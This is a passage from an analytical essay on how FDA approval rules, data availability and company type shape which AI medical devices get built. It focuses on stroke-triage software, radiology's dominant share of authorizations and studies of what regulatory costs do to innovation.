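The best-documented case of companies following a pioneer is QAS, the product code that began with Viz.ai's stroke alert in February 2018. In its 2020 order, the FDA said the new classification would help patients get useful devices, in part by "reducing regulatory burdens." The 85 later clearances under the code went to 27 manufacturer groups.

Viz.ai's next product under the code, Viz ICH, looks for bleeding in the brain, while the original looks for a blockage in a large artery. The FDA received the application on December 30, 2019 and cleared it on March 18, 2020, after 79 days, compared with 137 for the first product. Viz.ai later added Viz AAA, which triages CT scans of the abdomen. Aidoc has a version of its BriefCase-Triage software for scans of the arteries in the lungs.

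The 86 entries under QAS therefore include devices that are not stroke alerts. *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care* (Haq, Derhab and colleagues, 2024) started with the 55 devices that had the code by September 2024 and kept 29, dropping those for other conditions, those that covered stroke along with something else, and those with too little information. Of the 29, only seven look solely for a blocked large artery, as Viz.ai's original does. Another 19 look for bleeding in or around the brain, and three look for both. *AI in imaging* (Hill, 2024) examined 26 QAS devices from the three years to July 2023 and found a similar emphasis. Sixty-nine percent analyzed head scans for acute brain injury, and most of the rest analyzed chest scans for a clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta.

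The 29 stroke entries came from 17 companies. Fifteen of these companies had software that flags bleeding on a head CT scan, and seven had software that flags a blocked artery. This is about as close as the public records come to showing many developers working on one task. The bleeding alerts also performed similarly, catching 89 to 97 percent of cases in their makers' tests. Each maker used its own scans, so these results cannot show which product is best or whether later ones improved on earlier ones.

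The dates suggest that the 2018 grant did not prompt companies to develop the first stroke alerts. Haq and colleagues count three authorized in 2018, including Viz.ai's. The other two companies had probably started work before the grant, since they would otherwise have had less than eleven months to build and test their products and get them through review. If so, they may have expected the FDA to create such a route, but its existence cannot have been their reason for choosing the task. The grant could have had more influence on later entrants, including the makers of the eight stroke alerts authorized in 2020.

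The same special controls apply to every alert under QAS, so an alert for an abdominal emergency has to meet the same requirements as one for bleeding in the brain. Yet most companies chose the brain, so something other than the classification must have influenced them, such as the number of patients or what hospitals would buy. Even under the same controls, certification is harder for some conditions, because a company needs enough scans that show the condition, and these are harder to find when it is rare. A predicate for the same condition may also settle more of the questions about how to test a new product.

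### How often companies follow a pioneer

QAS is an extreme case. Of the 40 De Novo grants on the list, 22 created product codes under which later devices received 181 clearances. QAS accounts for 47 percent of those clearances. The next largest codes are for software that helps diagnose breast disease on MRI, with 21 clearances, and software that detects polyps during a colonoscopy, with 19. Sixteen of the 22 codes share 34 clearances, averaging about two each.

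Followers take time to appear, so the overall reuse rate of 22 in 40 probably understates how many classifications will eventually be reused. Of the 19 grants made before 2023, 16 already have at least one follower. Most pioneers can therefore expect somebody to use the classification they paid to establish, but few should expect nearly as many followers as Viz.ai had.

The 181 clearances make up only 11.7 percent of all 510(k) clearances on the list. The other 88 percent also needed predicates, but no AI company had first established their codes through one of these De Novo grants. A theory in which one AI company pays for a new classification and others follow therefore describes about an eighth of the clearances.

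Predicates can also lead developers away from the original task. Most predicates had predicates of their own, so researchers can trace a device back through several generations. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from devices without AI. The AI's task often changed from one generation to the next, especially in radiology, and they considered this a safety concern.

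This finding weakens the idea that 510(k) clearance limits companies to copying existing products. A developer can reach a new task in small steps, each close enough to the last to satisfy the FDA. Developers may still avoid tasks that are too far from any predicate. The finding also means researchers cannot assume that a device does the same job as its predicate.

### Whether the concentration is falling

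Radiology's share of new devices rose until 2020–2022 and then fell. If early predicates had locked developers into radiology, that share should have kept rising as more predicates accumulated. The table gives Alshahrani's shares, with annual rates calculated from the same counts.

| Period | Radiology's share | Radiology entries per year | Other entries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 35.7% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
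| 2016–2019 | 62.1% | 29.5 | 18.0 |
| 2020–2022 | 85.7% | 115.7 | 19.3 |
| 2023 to June 2026 | 76.8% | 214.3 | 64.9 |

Radiology's annual rate of entries nearly doubled in the last period, but the rate for all other specialties more than tripled. Radiology's share fell even when imaging equipment such as scanners is excluded, from about 80 to 69 percent, assuming all of that equipment went through the radiology panel.

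Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found almost the same fall, from 85.5 percent in 2020–2022 to 77.5 percent in 2023–2025. Their index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of each specialty, fell from 0.738 to 0.612. The index equals 1 if every device belongs to one specialty. Both studies used the FDA's list, so their agreement is a good check on the counting but doesn't show whether the list is missing devices.

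How much this counts against lock-in depends on the starting point. Alshahrani describes the change as a reversal from a peak, because radiology's share of all entries before 2023 was 75.4 percent, slightly below its share since then. Lee and Youn highlight neurology, gastroenterology-urology, anesthesiology and pathology as growing specialties, but none of them shows a statistically significant upward trend over the full three decades once the tests are corrected for the number of specialties. They also found that start-ups were more likely than large established manufacturers to win authorizations outside radiology.

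Product codes are further evidence that developers are spreading out. Eighty codes first appeared on the list between 2023 and June 2026, compared with 23 in 2020–2022. Growth in authorizations accounts for only part of the increase, since the number of new codes per 100 entries also rose, from 5.7 to 8.2.

A code that is new to the list may have been used before for devices without AI. Only 28 authorizations in the later period came through De Novo or premarket approval, so at least 52 of the 80 codes must have arrived through 510(k) clearance, which requires a predicate. Developers moved into new kinds of device, but most did not face the added burden of seeking authorization without a predicate. This is evidence against lock-in to radiology or a handful of tasks, but it does not show whether developers avoid work for which no predicate exists.

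A wider range of specialties also doesn't necessarily mean less crowding, because many developers who left radiology's panel went to the same task. Entries in gastroenterology-urology rose from four in 2020–2022 to 22 in the later period, and 16 of those 22 were for detecting polyps during a colonoscopy.

### The estimate that three diseases account for 60 percent of models

Deena Mousa, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a stronger claim about crowding in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, September 25, 2025). Mousa wrote that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of radiology AI models but only a minority of the imaging done in the United States. If this is right, developers focus on these conditions much more than patients' needs would suggest.

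Mousa gives no source for the 60 percent and does not say which models it covers. Shortly before the estimate, the essay mentions more than 700 FDA-cleared radiology models, so a reader would naturally take it as a share of those. Hill's figures make that very unlikely. Of the 350 radiology entries that Hill sorted by product code, 124 were hardware such as scanners, and the other 226 were software. If 60 percent of the entries, or 210, were for the three diseases, only 16 software products would be left for everything else. But the software included 23 products for planning radiation therapy, four for detecting fractures and 124 for general image processing.

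The estimate may be reasonable for a smaller group, such as software that looks for one named disease. Other evidence supports the general direction. *Applications of artificial intelligence (AI) in diagnostic radiology*, a 2020 survey that included products still in development, found that the brain was the most common target, that lung and breast software was also common, and that few products were for the liver, spine or thyroid. *Practical applications of AI in body imaging* (2025) searched a directory of 330 algorithms and found only 46 in the abdominal imaging category, of which 24 were relevant to radiologists who specialize in the abdomen. Neither study confirms the figure of 60 percent, which remains Mousa's estimate.

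Sales are concentrated too. In Radiology Business' *Radiology AI vendors shift focus to workflow integration and enterprise value*, an analyst from the market research company Signify Research put worldwide revenue from imaging AI at about $749 million in 2024 and said that most of it came from three or four areas, with stroke triage among the most successful. This could mean either that developers are crowding into a few tasks or that they have made products hospitals want for only a few tasks.

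### What the list leaves out

Each entry on the list is a single authorization, so a product can appear more than once. When Alshahrani grouped the 1,614 entries by manufacturer and product name, they became 1,195 devices, and radiology's share fell slightly, to 73.5 percent. Grouping removes some double counting, including of Aidoc's products, but it undercounts the tasks a company works on when the company, like Aidoc, uses one name for alerts about different conditions.

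The FDA's categories can also mislead, because the agency sorts devices by review panel and has no separate panel for psychiatry. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that no device on the list through 2025 was for psychiatry or behavioral health, a count taken from Golshani and Joseph's *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (2026). But some products for behavioral conditions probably appear under neurology, since Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest that autism may be one reason neurology has such a large share of devices for children.

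Zapotoczny and colleagues studied 952 entries and found that only 42 specifically covered patients under 18. Only five products were exclusively for children. Developers may have avoided pediatric devices because they are harder to certify, but a shortage of children's scans for training would have the same result.

The FDA's list of AI devices leaves out some AI used in medicine, because the agency exempts many low-risk devices from review before sale and software for office tasks such as scheduling is generally not a medical device. The agency compiles the list mainly by searching its public documents for AI terms, and it sometimes adds devices long after authorizing them. Software that reads scans needs authorization and is easy to recognize as AI, so the list probably makes medical AI look more focused on images than it is.

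The FDA's list leaves out applications that the agency rejected and, most seriously for the question of steering, projects that firms decided against. If hard-to-certify projects were common but usually failed, the list would look the same as if nobody had tried them.

*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted 1,357 American device listings and 125 Australian ones by what the AI does. Interpreting images and signals was the most common function in both countries, at 57.5 percent in the United States and 38.4 percent in Australia. Measurement and modeling accounted for 5.7 percent of the American listings and 20.8 percent of the Australian ones. Approval rules are only one possible reason for these differences, because the markets also differ and the Australian list is small.

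Authorization also doesn't show that a device is in use. The list still includes Papnet, a product authorized in 1995 that is no longer on the market. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists use AI at all. Fifteen authorized alerts for bleeding in the brain could all be in wide use, or two could have sold well and the other thirteen hardly at all.

### What would measure duplication

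To count the developers working on the same task, researchers need to define tasks more narrowly than product codes do. A definition would have to specify the condition, the type of scan, the patients and what the software does with the result. Even "detecting fractures" is too broad. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* found 21 products from 15 companies, but one covers most of the skeleton except the skull and neck, while another covers only the limbs and the bones that attach them to the trunk.

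Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, checked which tasks each AI product on the European market covers. They derived six tasks from four sets of recommendations for managing lung nodules, which are small spots that may be cancer. The tasks include finding a nodule, measuring it, assessing its growth and estimating the risk that it is malignant. Researchers could use this method to tell whether ten products all find nodules or divide the tasks among them.

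Some of the information for a broader study already exists. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* used two public directories, one European and one American, to sort products by disease and type of scan. Carey's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* describes a database that classifies more than 1,000 FDA-authorized devices by clinical function, AI function and the data they use. Researchers could combine these sources, merge successive versions of each product and remove products no longer on sale.

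A count of rival products for each task would not show what each product adds. For the brain-bleeding alerts, the most useful test would be to run all fifteen on the same scans. If the later products miss the same bleeds as the earlier ones, they add little accuracy, though they may still have lowered the price or reached hospitals that had no alert. Checking for those two effects would require sales records showing which hospitals bought which product and what they paid.

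To tell whether approval rules steer development, researchers would also need to know what alternatives companies considered. They could ask developers which projects they dropped, when, and what they expected certification to cost. The FDA has some of this information in the applications it turned down and in its confidential discussions with companies that never applied. If it gave researchers access to those files, they could compare the tasks that companies abandoned with the ones they brought to market.

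## The view that approval rules steer development

The argument that approval rules steer developers is that the first company to seek authorization for a new kind of product must pay to find out what evidence the regulator wants. Later companies can read this in public documents and copy the approach. On this view, companies therefore prefer to follow others, and they avoid tasks that nobody has certified.

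Suppose the first applicant spends $5 million on evidence, while later ones spend $1 million because they know what to measure and how many patients to include. If being first brings in an extra $3 million in sales, a company is $1 million better off when another goes first. Several companies could then wait for one another and work on products that already have a predicate, even if any of them would profit as the pioneer. If the head start were worth $5 million, the same companies would race to go first. The argument therefore depends on how much the head start is worth as well as on what the pioneer pays.

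### What the pioneer pays

The best measurements come from Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The data, described in an earlier version in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), cover 847 high-risk devices in 249 product codes. Their makers applied for premarket approval between 1977 and 2007, and all the devices were approved. The first device in a product code spent 34 percent longer in review than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs a company more than 7 percent of what it spends to bring a high-risk device to market.

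New drugs show the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs, reviews were about 2 percent longer for each later place in the order of entry, so pioneers had a slight advantage. Stern attributes the difference to the fact that drug companies know what an application must contain, while a device trial can take many forms and the FDA often has not said in advance which it will accept.

A pioneer's review could also take longer simply because reviewers need time to understand a new technology. Stern tested this explanation on heart devices. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997, it put some later models under new product codes because their design had changed, for instance by using two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Reviewers already understood how defibrillators worked, but the first model under a new code still had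 a longer review. Once Stern accounted for whether a device was in a new product code, whether its technology was new did not further explain the review time.

Uncertainty about the application itself seems to have mattered more. For nine types of device, the FDA published evaluation guidance only after it had approved several devices of that type. Reviews of later applications were about 40 percent shorter, a reduction of 6.1 months. The FDA published its guidance for drug-coated stents in 2008, six years after the first application and after five such stents had entered review. It chose when to publish and probably waited until its reviewers knew a device well, so their experience may account for some of the improvement.

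Guidance that arrives this late doesn't help the first developer of a new type of device. It may even strengthen the incentive to follow others, because it makes established types quicker to certify while approval for new types remains as uncertain as before.

The devices Stern studied were all high-risk, and nearly all predate modern AI. Few AI devices have gone through premarket approval, so for most AI developers the relevant comparison is between a De Novo request and a 510(k) application. A De Novo request has higher fees and typically takes longer to review, although Viz.ai's review was about as quick as an ordinary 510(k) review. A pioneer probably loses most before the review begins, while it designs and runs its studies.

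### What followers can reuse

In Stern's data, companies that followed a pioneer also needed premarket approval. They could learn from the pioneer what the FDA would accept, but they had to supply their own clinical evidence. AI companies that follow a De Novo grant benefit more from the pioneer's work, because they can use its device as a predicate.

Followers save mainly on working out what evidence they need. They save much less on producing it, because they still have to collect scans, establish the right answer for each one and test their software. The holds that the FDA placed on applications under one radiology code suggest that applicants can know the requirements and still fall short of them.

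Another chapter of Stern's dissertation suggests that device companies may value a rival's precedent. The chapter covers more than 1,500 experts who voted on new products at 110 FDA advisory committee meetings. Experts with financial conflicts of interest were 18 percent more likely than others to vote for a new medical device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug. The difference came from experts with ties to the applicant's competitors. Stern suggests that a favorable vote may make approval easier for later products, which could explain why these experts didn't oppose a rival's product as one would expect. They may also have simply thought well of a technology they had worked on.

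### Whether companies wait

Companies may go first even if it is expensive. Stern compared pioneers with followers among makers of heart and circulatory devices. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. This is what we would expect if the expense deters companies, because an unexpected delay hurts firms with little money most.

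But large firms also have more researchers and can pay for longer trials, so they might produce most new types of device under any rules. Stern's data also contain only devices that won approval, so a small firm that ran out of money trying to pioneer a new type would look the same as one that chose not to try.

Stern estimated that the extra 7.2 months equaled 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer could expect to sell without a rival, which implies a head start of roughly three to four years. Many companies would accept a slower review in exchange for that. Viz.ai's head start was much shorter, since the FDA authorized two other stroke alerts before the end of the same year. A shorter head start makes it more attractive to wait for another company to go first. Still, 40 AI devices have come through the De Novo route, so some companies do go first.

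Stern's comparison cannot show what the small firms would have built if going first had been cheaper. To find that out, researchers need cases in which the cost of approval changed while the technology stayed the same.

### When the FDA lowered the cost

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied medical device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class. In 12 cases, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, it moved a type from class III to class II, which let companies use 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. In other cases, such as ventilator tubing, it moved a type from class II to class I, where companies generally only have to register.

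Rogers compared each reclassified device type with three groups: types that had attracted similar numbers of patents, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified later. For moves from class III to II, all three comparisons gave results in the same direction, and activity in the reclassified types had not been growing faster than in the comparison groups beforehand. Rogers excluded moves that companies had petitioned for, because a company may petition when it already plans to invest. Patenting rose more in those cases.

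| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up 140–315% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Device submissions to the FDA | Up 140–315% | Not comparable, since most class I devices need no submission |
| Firms entering for the first time | Up 600% in FDA records | Up 72% in patent records |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
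| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61–71% |

Before a move from class III to class II, the average device type had about eight patent filings and one submission a year. A rise of 140 to 315 percent would take patent filings to between 19 and 33. The 600 percent increase in new firms started from a low base of one new firm every ten years.

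The timing suggests that the old rules affected both finished products and research. Submissions jumped immediately, too quickly for companies to have invented the products in response. Some companies had probably been waiting for a cheaper route, and some products may already have been on sale in Europe. Patent filings rose gradually, as they would if companies had started new projects. Later patents also received two to three times as many citations each, so the extra research doesn't look like mere copying.

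After the rules changed, submissions from companies with the least experience of FDA review rose by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced. This fits Stern's finding about who goes first, and Rogers's test is better because it compares the same device types before and after the change.

Rogers's results are strong evidence that approval costs affect what companies work on, but weaker evidence on whether those costs pull companies away from other work. If engineers had moved over from similar devices, activity there should have fallen, but Rogers found no such effect. The new work may have been additional, or it may have come from fields too distant for the study to detect. However, the number of established companies entering a newly reclassified device type for the first time rose fivefold, so at least some companies made different choices about what to develop.

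The results also concern device types that already existed, since every type that moved from class III to II in the main analysis had at least one earlier application for premarket approval. Rogers therefore reads the findings as evidence about improvements to existing technologies. They show that companies follow a pioneer more readily when doing so becomes cheaper, which supports half of the steering argument. They leave open whether the same companies would have created new types of device if that had become cheaper.

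The saving was also probably larger than most AI companies could expect. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies, in which FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for 510(k) clearance. Since 96 percent of AI devices already use 510(k), their makers have no comparable saving left to make. A closer test would be the software that the FDA moved from class III to II in January 2020. Ridley reported in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* that the change covered software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays, but not diagnostic software or triage alerts. Rogers's cases end in 2015, but the same method could compare these products before and after the change.

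The safety results do not support loosening the rules on AI. Rogers attributes the improvement after devices moved to class I mainly to lawsuits. In class II, companies could defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA rules, and they lost that defense when the rules no longer applied. Larger companies, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy, improved most. A later round of deregulation, in 2015, covered devices that had no such legal protection and brought no detectable improvement.

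Rogers also estimated that moving a device type from class III to II tended to make it safer only if the type was more than about 30 years old, and moving it from class II to I only if it was more than about 63 years old. Stroke alerts have been on the market only since 2018, so they are well below both ages.

Testing also produces information that doctors and hospitals use. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared European and American medical device rules and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American requirements, although testing also delayed products and made entry more expensive. The evidence may still be worth collecting even if the testing requirement discourages the first company to develop a product.

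### Slow proof in cancer research

Certification takes developers time as well as money. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) studies how that time affects cancer research. Companies usually have to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients would survive longer without the drug.

"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?" compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One, funded by a company, enrolled men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The other, funded by the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, enrolled men with localized cancer, followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies generally file when they discover a drug. A company that filed just before an 18-year trial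 would have about two years of protection left when the trial ended.

Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with data on survival. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients with metastatic cancer, about 10 percent of whom survive five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localized cancer, about 70 percent of whom survive that long. More than 17,000 trials were for recurrent cancers, and fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. These differences changed little after a rough adjustment for the life-years lost to each kind of cancer.

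These counts could mean that scientists have better ideas for treating advanced cancer. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which trials may use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival, so that trials can be short even when patients live long. If better ideas explained the pattern, researchers would still have run fewer trials in these cancers for patients who live longer, but they did not.

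Society also has good reason to prefer quick results, so a bias toward short trials may not be a mistake. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. Longer expected trials reduced both kinds of research, but reduced private research significantly more. All six cancer prevention technologies that the FDA had approved relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

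The researchers then estimated that, among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone, longer delays led to the loss of about 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per life-year. This estimate assumes that shorter trials would have the same effect for other cancers as for those with surrogate endpoints, so it is less certain than the pattern it is based on.

This is the best evidence that slow proof can drive companies away from valuable work, but it is weaker evidence against approval rules in particular. Budish and colleagues blame the extra bias in private research on fixed patent terms and on companies that care too much about the near future. Proving that a drug extends life would take about as long even if the law didn't require it.

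Patents create a similar problem for medical devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which three more years of protection for high-risk devices in Europe would raise development effort there by about 13 percent. The effect on AI software may be smaller, because it can become obsolete long before its patent expires.

The cancer evidence also counts against the assumption that easily certified work is less valuable. When regulators accept a valid early measure, a neglected task becomes easier to certify and companies move toward it. If the measure is poor, companies move just as readily toward drugs that improve the measurement without extending lives.

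Makers of stroke alerts can already show that a specialist sees an urgent scan sooner, instead of showing that more patients recover. The time saved is a plausible substitute for recovery if hospitals act on the alert, because faster treatment may limit brain damage. The treatment software in the opening example has no comparable early measure. If a scan taken a week after treatment reliably predicted whether a patient would walk a year later, the software's maker could follow each patient for only a week.

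### Software that assists and software that acts alone

Approval rules may also affect how much of a doctor's job a company tries to automate. Most radiology software assists a doctor who still reads every scan and may catch what the software misses. Software that acts alone has no such check, so a regulator has reason to demand much stronger evidence.

The difference in evidence can be very large. Suppose a company tests its software on scans that all show bleeding in the brain, and the software misses none. After 29 scans, the company can be 95 percent confident that the software catches at least 90 percent of bleeds. To be as confident that it catches at least 99.9 percent, the company needs about 3,000 scans. The FDA has no general rule that sets these thresholds, but the makers of the stroke alerts that Haq and colleagues reviewed reported that their software caught 89 to 97 percent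 of bleeds. That rate can be useful in an alert that moves scans up the queue. If the same software removed scans it classified as normal from the queue, 3 to 11 of every 100 patients with bleeds would go home or wait without a doctor having looked at their scans.

A company whose model could do both jobs therefore has reason to sell the alert. Hospitals would respond faster to emergencies but get little relief from reading scans, because doctors would still read all of them. Companies can get permission for software that acts alone. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The higher bar for such software is partly a response to real risk, so it may be justified even though it discourages some products.

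Keeping a doctor involved can make certification harder. For software that points out or diagnoses abnormalities, a company may have to run a study in which many doctors read the same scans with and without the software. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, an article on Harrison.ai's website, objects that such studies are expensive and often unlike ordinary practice. It supports a suggestion that the FDA rely mainly on tests of the software alone. Viz.ai's study of its original alert was simpler and used only two neuroradiologists for comparison.

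According to Carey, the FDA holds that evaluation methods differ between software that detects a possible abnormality and software that scores how suspicious it is. A company that wants one product to do both has more to prove, so it has a reason to sell the two functions separately.

Assistive software can still be broad. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported in September that the FDA had given 510(k) clearance to a product that helps doctors find lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities. Its maker built it from a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. In November, the agency gave breakthrough device designation to software that drafts entire radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation brings closer contact with reviewers but is not permission to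 sell. These cases suggest that the rules push companies more strongly toward keeping a doctor in charge than toward focusing on a single disease.

### The petition to exempt experienced companies

Harrison.ai tried to reduce the regulatory work of adding new findings. Its petition, which a consulting firm filed in October 2025, covered triage alerts and software that detects or diagnoses abnormalities on medical images. Under the terms published in the Federal Register (2025), a company with one cleared triage product could have launched others under the same regulation without a new 510(k) application. A company with a clearance under any of three regulations for detection and diagnosis software could have done the same for future products under all three. The special controls would have stayed in force, and companies would have had to monitor their products after sale.

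The plan would have kept doctors in charge. One condition in a comment by the American College of Radiology (ACR) is that companies sell only to sites that have training programs and whose users can interpret the images without the software.

The petition mainly argued that the existing rules make products narrower. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, it said manufacturers often sharply limit what they offer in the United States. Harrison.ai has nine FDA clearances covering 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* contrasts this with Sydney and London, where it says radiologists can use tools that look for hundreds of findings.

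Harrison.ai had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the comparison is useful because it covers similar technology under different rules. It supports a narrower conclusion than the petition's, because companies had already built the broad tools. American rules had limited what they sold in the United States rather than what they developed. The same rules could still influence what a company builds if it depends on American sales.

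*Closing the AI Innovation Gap* also alleges that companies drop findings or narrow a product's use after feedback from the FDA, and that the agency keeps no systematic record of this. If that is right, such a record would be useful because it could show which capabilities companies had built and then withheld, although some of those may not have worked well enough to sell.

Most of the more than 45 comments on the petition opposed it, and the FDA refused it on April 1, 2026. The agency argued that an earlier clearance does not prove that a company can develop the next product competently, and that it could not assess each company's monitoring plan from the petition. It also rejected the claim that doctors would readily notice errors. When software flags a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the software was right. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week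 at FDA*, notes that the agency also thought it could not legally grant the exemption.

RSNA objected that the exemption would let entirely new products, including ones built on novel methods, reach patients without review. According to Radiology Business, members of the American College of Radiology feared that some companies would interpret the conditions too loosely.

The exemption could have shifted development in either of two directions. Suppose an alert for a rare abdominal emergency would earn $600,000 but cost $1 million to certify. No company would build it. If the exemption cut the certification cost to $300,000, a company that already sold a bleeding alert could add it at a profit. Patients with less common conditions would benefit, and companies would have less reason to concentrate on the same few conditions.

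But the exemption would not have helped products outside these regulations. In the opening example, the treatment software cost $4 million more to certify than the stroke alert, so it had to earn at least that much more before a company would choose it. If an experienced company's cost for the alert fell from $1 million to $200,000, the treatment software would have to earn at least $4.8 million more. As in the example of two firms and two projects, the choice depends on the gap between the two costs, which the exemption would have widened.

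The petition would also have favored established companies, which needed help least. A newcomer would still have needed a full 510(k) clearance before it qualified, while an established rival could keep adding products. In Rogers's data, inexperienced companies responded most when approval became cheaper. The petition would therefore probably have led established companies to cover more conditions with the kinds of software they already sold, but done little to get any company to take on tasks without a precedent.

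In its refusal, the FDA instead pointed companies to plans that let them agree on certain future changes in advance. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't remove the main obstacle, because a company that wants to add many findings must still meet the same evidence requirements.

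## The view that data, payment and existing products explain the pattern

Radiology might dominate medical AI even if approval took no time or money, because developers there have plenty of data, tasks that suit current methods, paying customers and existing machines to improve.

### Why developers started with images

To train software to recognize a disease, a company needs many machine-readable examples, each labeled with the right answer. Radiology had them first. Lee and Youn point to DICOM, a standard format for medical images that dates from the 1980s and 1990s, decades before other specialties had anything similar. Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021), in *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, add that hospitals collect scans in the course of ordinary care, so large datasets already exist. The number of scans has also grown faster than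 the number of people trained to read them, which gives hospitals a reason to buy software that helps.

The need for examples favors common conditions too. A company that wants 1,000 scans showing a disease has to search 10,000 scans if one in ten shows it, and a million if one in a thousand does.

Reading a scan also suits current methods, because the software receives one kind of input and gives a short answer that experts can check. The treatment software in the opening example is harder to develop, because a patient's record shows what happened after the treatment they received but not what would have happened after a different one. The developer would have to estimate that from other patients, who may have been healthier or sicker to begin with. This would be just as difficult if the FDA did not exist.

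If data are the main cause, other specialties should gain AI devices as they build up digital records. Lee and Youn suggest that this has happened in pathology, where laboratories began scanning slides, and in gastroenterology, where researchers assembled labelled colonoscopy videos. Pathology authorizations rose from one in 2020–2022 to six in 2023–2025. These numbers are small, and Lee and Youn did not measure how much data each specialty had.

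Intensive care is a more useful case because its AI devices face the same approval rules but can draw on different data. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) found 36 AI devices for intensive care on sale in the United States or Europe. Of these, 42 percent used signals such as heart rhythms, 25 percent used electronic health records, and only 25 percent worked from images. The paper compares them with an earlier study of FDA-authorized AI devices, in which 84 percent worked from images. Among the intensive care devices, 36 percent made predictions, compared with 1.5 percent in the earlier study. Of the 27 sold in the United States, 24 had come through 510(k) clearance, so developers had used the ordinary route for quite different tasks.

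Access to hospitals also seems to matter. Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, linked FDA records to companies' patents, publications and finances. Companies that did more AI research with outside partners were more likely to bring an AI device to market, especially if the companies were small. Industry and clinical partners made the most difference, and universities the least. Clinical partners can supply patient data, but they can also help a company test its product for the FDA, so this result fits both this view and the view that approval rules steer development. The study covers only radiology, cardiovascular devices and neurology, and does not explain why companies chose one of these fields over another.

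### Scanner makers and start-ups

A company that makes scanners already has customers, a sales force and a product that AI can improve. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that six companies held 24.5 percent of the 952 entries they studied. Five of the six make scanners (GE HealthCare, Siemens, Canon, Philips and United Imaging), and the sixth is Aidoc.

Lee and Youn compared types of manufacturer across 1,430 authorizations up to the end of 2025. They defined large incumbents as companies founded before 2000 with more than 1,000 employees, and start-ups as companies founded in 2010 or later that were still at an early stage or had not yet gone public.

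| Type of manufacturer | Companies | Authorizations | In radiology | Radiology's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbents | 70 | 385 | 358 | 93.0% |
| Start-ups | 474 | 928 | 666 | 71.8% |
| Other small and medium-sized firms | 27 | 104 | 67 | 64.4% |
| Technology companies | 5 | 13 | 3 | 23.1% |

Lee and Youn found that 28 percent of start-ups' authorizations were outside radiology, compared with 7 percent of incumbents'. After adjusting for the period, they estimated that the odds of an authorization being outside radiology (the number outside divided by the number within) were 5.1 times as high for start-ups as for incumbents. The 95 percent confidence interval is 3.3 to 7.8, or 2.0 to 12.7 after accounting for many companies having several devices. Some start-ups may be in the wrong category, because Lee and Youn classified the less active companies by founding year and naming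 conventions.

For technology companies the estimated odds ratio is 50.6, but it comes from only 13 authorizations held by five firms. Ten were outside radiology and three were in it, for an unadjusted odds ratio of about 44. Moving one of the ten into radiology would lower that ratio to about 30, and moving one of the three out would raise it to about 73. The confidence interval for the estimate runs from 13 to 199, so technology companies clearly differ from scanner makers, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

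All these companies faced the same FDA rules, so differences between the companies must have led them to different fields. The obvious difference is their existing products, but these also make approval easier, since a company with a cleared scanner can use it as the predicate for a version with AI. The comparison therefore doesn't separate an incumbent's commercial reasons for staying in radiology from its regulatory ones.

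Scanner makers don't account for most of radiology's lead either. Excluding the large incumbents, like excluding imaging equipment, lowers radiology's share of authorizations only modestly, from 77 to 70 percent. Most start-ups had no scanner business to protect, yet more than two-thirds of start-ups' authorizations were in radiology.

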